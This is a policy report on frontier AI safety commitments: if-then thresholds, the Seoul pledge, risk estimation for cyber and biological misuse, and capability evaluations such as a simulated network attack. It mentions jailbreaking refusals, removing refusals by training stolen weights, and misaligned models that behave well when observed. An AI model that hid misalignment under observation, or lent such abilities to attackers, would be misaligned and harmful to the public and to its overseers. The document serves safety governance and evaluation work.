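# Safety commitments proposed for frontier AI developers, and the reasons for them

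## What developers are asked to commit to, and why

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, but Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train very large models. Since 2023, researchers, governments and some of the developers themselves have proposed practices for these companies to commit to. A company would test each new model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards to match the results, hold the model back if the safeguards are inadequate, and let outsiders check the work. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though European and Californian rules now cover some of the same practices.

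The proposals address severe risks, meaning mass casualties, billions of dollars in damage, or lasting loss of human control. Four dangers recur. A model might help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon. It might automate cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. It might match human experts at AI research, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can build protections. Or it might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend, perhaps while behaving well when observed.

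Companies agree far more about the risks of biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks than about those of automated AI research and misalignment or loss of control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons among their risks and at least ten list cyberattacks, but only six list automated AI research, and three list misalignment or loss of control by name. In an earlier brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, member companies agreed on weapons and cyberattacks but reported no broad consensus on which other risks to include.

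A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reduces these frameworks to two parts. The company states in advance the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without more protection, and it commits to adding that protection, or stopping, once those conditions hold. The conditions are usually capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability, such as being able to help a science graduate make and use a biological weapon. A company could instead adopt a risk threshold, which is a ceiling on expected harm or on the probability and severity of harm. Risk is closer to what people care about, but nobody has a reliable way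 to measure it, so companies use capability as a proxy.

### Why ask the developers

The obvious alternative to a company's promise is a law, so the effort that has gone into promises needs some explaining.

Developers are asked to make commitments partly because they see a new capability before anyone else does, and they don't always predict it. Describing its policy around the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder but real case from 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests before release could not rule out help with biological weapons. The companies held the test results, and a regulator without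 access to them would have had nothing to act on.

The harm would also fall largely on people outside the company, which collects the revenue from a release while most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have been its customers. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) uses Covid-19 as a reference point for catastrophic damage, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. No developer could pay compensation on that scale, so the fear of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. This is a good argument for requiring developers to do more than they would choose to, but a weaker one for leaving the choice to them, as the people who proposed voluntary commitments mostly knew.

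Advocates of voluntary safety frameworks defended them as quick to adopt. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed the idea behind these frameworks, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that companies could adopt such policies within months and that regulators could later borrow whatever worked. METR never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. A month after publication, when readers worried that it was offering companies a way around regulation, it amended the text to say explicitly that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky's 2024 timetable was similar: a year or two of voluntary experiment, then industry standards and audits, with regulation possible from about two years out.

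The last reason to commit early is that a company can judge more honestly whether a model would be too dangerous to release before the model exists, when no launch date or sales forecast depends on the answer. A company that commits early also knows which safeguards it has to build. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the safeguards that its policy would require for the next class of models. This is the company's own account, but it describes real work undertaken before any dangerous model existed. An early promise may still not survive the pressure to release such a model, and a company can rewrite a rule it set for itself. Karnofsky writes in his Carnegie Endowment essay that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

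### The if-then commitment

Most of the proposals take the form of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or stop the work. Safeguards here means anything that reduces the risk from a capable model, including trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, limits on access, monitoring and security. The idea came out of work in 2023 by METR, then called ARC Evals. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of that work's intellectual content. Karnofsky, who also took part, put the idea in general form in an essay the following year, under a name he credits to another paper, and gave the example that explains it best.

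For expert advice on weapons of mass destruction, Karnofsky sets the threshold at a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone who went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A company with such a model may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also keep the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to reach them. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even store it, until it can.

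Security and refusals each fail without the other. Strong security doesn't stop an ordinary user from jailbreaking the model, which means talking it out of its refusals. And anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, even if they were perfect.

The commitment has political appeal because it requires little beyond testing until a model crosses the threshold for dangerous capabilities. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can support it because it will soon restrict developers, and someone who expects them never to arrive can support it because it probably never will. METR made this argument explicitly, both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought worry was premature. For the commitment to work, METR also wanted each company to specify which observations would show that continuing is unsafe, which protections current models need, how it will catch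 early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how anyone could verify that it kept its word.

The weakest part of an if-then commitment is the "if", because it is hard to test whether a model has a dangerous ability. Testing directly whether a model can coach a novice through building a weapon would mean giving novices the model and a laboratory and letting them try, which nobody is going to do. When Karnofsky wrote, developers mostly relied on easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and he recommended leaving a margin so that safeguards take effect before a model clearly has the ability. He conceded that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability. He also thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and saw that they could slow careful companies while careless ones rush ahead. The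 escape clause that he and METR both allowed for in that case remains one of the most disputed parts of the scheme.

### What experts endorsed in 2023

Some months before METR's post, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues tried to find out which practices already had support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), they sent a questionnaire to 92 specialists in AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4 percent) replied. The questionnaire had 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do.

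Most respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. On average, 85.2 percent somewhat or strongly agreed with a practice and 4.6 percent disagreed, and the mean score across all 50 was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2. Seven practices each drew agreement from 98 percent, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The one practice without majority agreement was telling rival companies before deploying a powerful model, though more respondents were neutral or unsure about it than opposed.

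Pausing development if dangerous capabilities are found scored 1.6 overall, with 1.4 among company staff and 1.9 among everyone else. Notifying a government before deployment scored 0.5 among company staff and 1.5 among academics. Treating internal use of a model like an external release scored 1.0. With 25 respondents from companies and 13 from each of the other two groups, none of the gaps on single items was statistically significant, so they are at most weak evidence that the groups disagree. Across all the statements together, company staff agreed significantly more than the others did.

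A survey like this can show that a particular community had no serious objection to a list of practices in the spring of 2023, but not that the practices work. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite based on their record in this field, and acknowledge a likely bias toward people they knew. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, which seems right, because it is easy to endorse "evaluate models for dangerous capabilities" when nobody has said which capabilities, how thoroughly to look, or what happens after a bad result. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the survey, roughly 15 seconds a statement. The survey is weak evidence on the hard questions, but it does explain why the same items keep appearing in later proposals.

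### The Seoul commitments

A year later many of those items became a public pledge. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention that winter, is on neither list. By then, 17 Chinese companies had made a domestic pledge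 that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul commitments.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which has three "outcomes". The first is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They assess their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how they will keep risk below them. The second is accountability, which requires companies to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to meet these commitments. The third is transparency toward the public and governments. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, but not all of them met that deadline.

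The strongest clause, under the first outcome, commits companies in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. The drafters added that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, but they did not name anyone to do the assessing. A company need only explain how external actors take part, "if at all", so it could comply by stating that none do. Companies may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

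The pledge therefore constrains the companies only weakly, but it did give outsiders a common text to hold all 16 of them to. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, quoted in the British announcement, welcomed it partly because governments lacked the visibility to assess the risks. In the same announcement, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the summit to work on shared risk thresholds. The companies had just undertaken to set their own.

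### How the practices fit together

METR's list, the survey and the Seoul text differ in wording but describe much the same chain of practices, in which each link depends on the ones before it:

- Thresholds come first. Unless a company has said beforehand which abilities call for more protection, it can explain away almost any test result.
- Capability evaluations are tests of whether a model can do the dangerous thing. They are only as good as the elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do.
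- Safeguards have to match the threshold, and someone has to argue that they suffice; a structured argument of this kind, with evidence, is a safety case. The need for them can begin during training and while a model is still in use only inside the company. At release, a developer can also limit the risk by going in stages or by giving some capabilities only to users it has checked.
- Then somebody decides whether to release, restrict or stop. With a vague threshold or a weak test, this decision falls back on the judgement of people who have a product to ship.
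- Outside checks, through external evaluators, public reports and law, bear on every earlier link, since otherwise one company sets the threshold, runs the test, grades its own safeguards and profits from the release.

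## Setting the thresholds

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds need different kinds of evidence. For cyberattacks, a capability threshold might be a model's ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. A risk threshold might be a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use the model to cause a given amount of damage. Testers can check the capability in a laboratory, but assessing the risk also requires estimates of how many criminals would use the model, whether they could get access to it, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

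### Capability and risk

Other dangerous industries mostly define their thresholds by risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

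Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing the same for AI. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company can't satisfy it by testing for the wrong ability. It can also put different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, a company could accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens without noticing. A risk threshold also lets the developer choose the cheapest safeguard that works, which is useful because today's safeguards may soon be out of date.

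The risks are hard to estimate because there are few past incidents, and the worst outcomes are rare events that even mature industries struggle to quantify. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack and where a society is vulnerable. Because the estimates depend so much on judgement, a company that wants to release a model can usually arrive at a low one, and a risk threshold gives it a reason to. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, instead of asking anyone to estimate the total risk. This would make it harder for the company to influence the total, though it would presumably still choose the assessors.

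Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide how much risk is too much, and existing practice gives little guidance. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly likelihood of anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because some of the largest benefits, such as scientific advances, may never appear in a developer's accounts.

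Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which they can test. First, someone, ideally a regulator, states how much risk is acceptable. The company then builds a risk model, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide which specific requirements to impose on power plants.

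In this scheme, the risk estimate helps set the capability threshold but does not determine it. A company could keep a threshold that the estimate suggests is too risky if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits. This seems right while the estimates are so poor, but it also gives a company two excuses for ignoring an estimate it dislikes. The paper partly addresses this by proposing that exceeding a risk threshold should at least oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the decision. It also proposes giving risk thresholds more weight as estimates improve.

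Regulators also use a cruder measure than either, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure and even to forecast, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

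Research from 2024 found that developers mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, since an ability does little damage if the people who would misuse it can't get the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still starts from possibility. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum a model would need to follow one of them. It considers likelihood later, when it judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, and it concedes that this judgement will often be partly subjective.

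### Harm compared with what?

Cybercrime and bioterrorism existed before language models, so a risk threshold for them normally applies to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. Koessler and colleagues point out that this increase has to be measured in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. They also note that nobody has settled what to compare a new model with. The baseline could be a world without AI or a world with today's models, and it might or might not include the company's own earlier models.

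Developers compare their models with different baselines. For its threshold on helping novices with biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. When Google decides whether the risk of an external release is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, so its own release looks less risky if a similarly capable rival has few safeguards.

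With a fixed baseline, the added risk accumulates as models improve and eventually passes the limit. A baseline that moves with the market can hide the same increase, because each new model adds only a little risk beyond the one before. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a company also counts the models it expects its rivals to release, and behaves recklessly partly because it expects them to. Fixing the baseline to a particular year avoids this problem, but the comparison becomes more artificial every year, because people in 2028 won't be choosing between a new model and the search engines of 2021.

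### Good enough thresholds, and for which harms

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, despite these difficulties, and erring on the side of safety. Because an estimate for a rare catastrophe may span too broad a range to give a company a specific cutoff, they recommend setting the threshold well below the point of real danger and supplementing the numbers with qualitative judgement. They also want developers to test abilities in combination, because a model that is good at hacking becomes more dangerous if it can also work for long periods without supervision. In their view, companies, governments, academics and civil society should set the thresholds by deliberating together.

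The margin of safety is the most useful of these recommendations, because a company can use it to decide what to do when its evidence is inconclusive. Developers already work this way to some extent. In 2025, three of them strengthened their safeguards although they had not shown that their models were dangerous.

Raman and colleagues also want the list of intolerable risks to include large-scale discrimination, toxic content, misinformation and socioeconomic disruption. They worry that a narrow focus on weapons and other advanced abilities does too little to hold developers responsible for harms that current models already cause. They left these harms out of their first draft, in November 2024, and added them after workshops with outside experts.

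These harms may deserve just as much attention, but a capability threshold is a poor tool for most of them. Discrimination by an automated hiring system depends on who uses it and for what, and it builds up over many decisions, so it doesn't begin at a particular level of model ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Most of the Berkeley additions would fail the last condition. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same update and now handles it through rules for how its models behave and how customers may use them.

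### Putting a number on expected harm

The fullest attempt so far to carry out the method of Koessler and colleagues is Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want minimum thresholds that every frontier developer would share, and for deliberate misuse they start from expected harm. They divide a danger into pathways, which are distinct ways for the harm to come about. For each pathway they calculate:

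expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They estimate the harm from each pathway twice, once for a world without AI and once with the model available, and subtract the first estimate from the second. The sum of these differences over all the pathways is the harm the model adds. A further multiplier adjusts the total for who can access the model.

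One of the ten cyber pathways is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals take over a company's network and demand payment. The values below are for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, assuming anyone can use the model through a public interface.

| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
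|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50,000 | 0.50 | $4 million | $100 billion |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 5,000 | 0.60 | $4 million | $12 billion |
| With AI, in total | 55,000 | | | $112 billion |

The model therefore adds $12 billion a year on this pathway. Across all ten, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion.

Anterola and colleagues chose these values as assumptions to illustrate their method, and they warn against basing any release decision on them. The 0.60 comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten tries. No comparable evidence supports the assumption that AI adds 10 percent more attempts. For the baseline values, the researchers took an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and chose numbers for the ten pathways that add up to that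 total. The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure in the model rises or falls with the estimate.

The answer also depends heavily on choices that look minor. The simulated attack gave a success rate of 0.60, but the paper also estimates the rate for this kind of attack by multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages, which gives 0.084. The paper notes that this conflict is unresolved. Using 0.084 reduces the added harm on the ransomware pathway from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only the 5,000 extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 from 0.50 to 0.60, which seems at least as plausible, the added harm would be $32 billion.

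A larger problem with using the total to set a threshold is that it depends little on the ability in question. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other high-volume crime, so a model that never completed the simulated attack would still score $49.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with a reference of $1 billion, taken from a California law's definition of catastrophic risk. By their own values, weaker models would have passed that level long before any model could take over a corporate network. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, but even if that prevented all the high-volume crime, about $18 billion would remain.

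The exercise still has some value, because anyone who uses the formula has to write down each assumption where others can attack it. A company that merely declares a risk acceptable has not done that. But the numbers cannot yet be used to decide where the capability threshold should go, which is the use Koessler and colleagues had in mind. Anterola and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they base their proposed cyber threshold instead on the first time a model completes the simulated attack from start to finish.

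### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

The thresholds that companies have actually published are verbal. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026. In outline:

| Company and level | What puts a model over the line |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It removes bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation |
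| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets |
| Google DeepMind, single level | It gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No threshold since version 3.0 |

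OpenAI rates an ability High if it amplifies existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it opens new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Critical for cyberattacks. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 removed the entry without deciding on one.

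OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that would result. A model that automates break-ins at well-defended companies reaches OpenAI's High threshold regardless of how criminals use it. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold only if someone concludes that attackers would use it to cause severe additional harm. An analyst might reasonably doubt that if, for example, criminals already had plenty of stolen passwords and their income was limited by how many ransoms they could collect. The model could then be above OpenAI's threshold and below Google DeepMind's, even if everyone agreed about its abilities.

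Two releases in April 2026 showed a starker difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten tries. OpenAI classed it as High, added safeguards, and gave vetted users wider access through a new programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten tries, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions, but its policy did not require any in response to the model's hacking ability, whereas OpenAI had committed in advance to precautions that applied to a weaker model.

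### Automated AI research

The formula for expected harm doesn't work for AI that does AI research, because there is no single pathway to model. Faster progress would bring many other dangers sooner, possibly before anyone had prepared for them. Companies have instead based thresholds on the research itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that either of two conditions can meet. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. The new pace must be double both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI.

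Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year, and the gains compound. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods let them get the same result with a third as much. Together these amount to a 9-fold scale-up. At double the pace, a single year would bring a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, since research also depends on other things.

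OpenAI's comparable threshold is a model that produces a whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum of five times the trend rate of progress for at least three months, which is meant to fit all three companies' thresholds. They argue that this matches Anthropic's doubling if one counts the extra progress. A year at double speed yields two years' progress, and three months at five times normal speed yield fifteen months' progress, so the gain is twelve months in both cases.

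The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Based on a chart that Anthropic published, it estimates that the company's models went from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year in the earlier trend. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of roughly 2.7, and Mythos Preview fell well short of the proposed minimum.

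The minimum fits the companies' own thresholds less well than it appears to. A company whose progress ran at three times the trend for a full year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what Anthropic's doubling requires, but would stay well below a factor of five. The factor of 2.7 measured for Mythos Preview is also more than a doubling, although it covers less than five months and doesn't show that automation was the cause. The rate of progress also doesn't capture Anthropic's first condition, because a company might have models that could replace its researchers while a shortage of chips held its progress close to the old trend.

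Anterola and colleagues call the index conservative because it measures the progress that went into making a model, not what the model later contributes to research. They give this as a reason why every company should be willing to accept the minimum. It is also a reason to expect the warning to come late, which is a serious fault if the fear is that progress will outrun the people trying to control it.

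### The case for common minimums

The argument for shared thresholds doesn't depend on these numbers being right. The Frontier Model Forum expects each company to explain why it chose its thresholds. Anterola and colleagues find that the companies have given limited justification and often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't compare two thresholds or check whether a model has crossed one. A company with a loose threshold can then claim to be keeping much the same promise as a company with a strict one, which puts pressure on the strict company to loosen its own. A common minimum would relieve some of that pressure and still let any company set a stricter threshold.

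Google writes that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A shared minimum is meant to reduce this dependence on what other developers do, but it would have to apply to everyone and be enforced, and so far nobody can enforce one.

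A common minimum looks most workable for cyber. Under the proposal, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the simulated network attack even once within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, so a success marks a real change, and another laboratory could repeat the test. To guard against a lucky run, the proposal also requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds nothing, because a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero under the specified method. The rule therefore amounts to one success in a number of tries set in advance. It is still usable, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered it.

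Setting thresholds for biology is much harder. The companies now use largely similar wording for the lower level, which covers help for people with basic training who want to make known weapons, but Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a number. A biological attack involves choosing an agent, acquiring, enhancing and preparing it, delivering it, and avoiding detection. The probability of success is roughly the product of the probabilities at each stage. Models already help a great deal with planning. But if the chance of success at planning alone rose from 50 percent to certainty, the probability of a successful attack would only double, and it would still be tiny if the laboratory stages were very unlikely to succeed.

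That reassurance is limited because an attacker may have several ways to obtain or spread a pathogen, which makes those stages easier than a single estimate suggests, and because laboratory automation is reducing some of the practical barriers. The size of these effects is unknown. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so researchers cannot check estimates against past cases, as they can for ransomware. No available test is at once hard enough for current models, independently validated, and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack. For now, any common number for biology would be expert opinion, and agreement on it would make it look better founded than it is.

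The other difficulty is that thresholds that seem clear when models are far below them can turn vague as models get closer. In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 that month acknowledged that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risks the policy was about, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. It found even the lower threshold hard to apply with confidence.

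By July Anthropic had rewritten the upper threshold. It now covers models that can substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new wording is more specific and probably closer to what the company was worried about all along. It requires a more capable model than "significant help" did, but it also lowers the scale of harm from far beyond Covid-19 to comparable with it or worse. Anthropic made the change when, by its own account, models already met the old wording, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the company clarified the threshold or moved it.

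A common threshold would make it harder for one developer to make such a change alone, but it would also have kept the old, bad wording in force for longer. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether each one's argument for safety is adequate. In biology, a shared numerical threshold would have little basis, so this kind of oversight may be more realistic to ask for.

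## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Capability evaluations measure a model's success on set tasks in a laboratory, but a capability threshold describes what someone could do with the model in the outside world. The developer has to infer real-world capability from the test results, and this inference is often wrong because of choices testers made before the test began.

### From the threat to the verdict

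An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might use the model to do harm and how. For cyberattacks, the threat might be a criminal who has got into a company's network, perhaps with a stolen password, and wants an AI agent to carry out the rest of the attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a task that fits this threat model, a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues based their proposed cyber threshold on it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal data from a protected database, which requires it to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the task.

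The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. The public version of a model may refuse to hack, but someone could get around the refusal, so testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it tools and a computing budget. In The Last Ones, the model gets standard hacking software and a simple program that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Testers can also train the model further on the kind of task being tested, which matters most if thieves might get the weights or the developer plans to publish them.

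Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, seven promised a serious effort of this kind. OpenAI's policy called for testing at the highest settings with the best available tools, and Microsoft's called for as much effort as the attackers in its threat models could make. Microsoft's standard is more useful, because testers who put in less effort than a real attacker will tend to underestimate the danger. OpenAI conceded that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since tools keep improving after the test.

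Testers then score the attempts, and their choice of score can change the conclusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Average progress is useful for ranking models, but a full completion is better evidence that an attack could work.

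Failures are harder to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model may stall because it can't hack the next machine or because it can't sustain a long plan. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

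The last step is to compare the result with the threshold, but the two involve very different targets. OpenAI's High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened targets", while The Last Ones has a deliberately planted route to the goal, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access. A completed attack is evidence that a model has reached OpenAI's threshold, but somebody still has to judge whether that evidence is enough.

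### When to test, and how much margin to leave

A model that is just below a threshold when tested may be above it a few months later, because users find better prompts and build better tools. Developers therefore need a safety margin that covers the time until the next test. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR quotes, required models to be far enough below the thresholds for the company to be confident in its existing safeguards. Under the policy, the company would check a model again, and do a full assessment if needed, after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months of improvements in elicitation and further training.

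Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is about 2.4-fold growth in six months. The estimate covers successive models, so it overstates how much one finished model would gain. However, two models released that April exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

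Proposals call for tests at several points because the dangers begin at different times:

- Before training there is no model to test, so a developer can only forecast. OpenAI's framework allows for forecasts to decide which checkpoint, or saved intermediate version, the company should assess during development.
- During training, a model's weights already exist and someone could steal them. METR adds that developers may be able to detect some forms of misalignment only at this stage.
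- Before internal use, the concern is what agents could do with access to the company's own systems. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its staff will use if they are a substantial advance.
- Before release, a developer can still fix a mistake cheaply. If it publishes the weights, it can never withdraw them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for a full risk assessment at this point, with lighter tests at set points along the way.
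- After release, better tools can change the result. Microsoft repeats its initial screening at least every six months. Naver aims for every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

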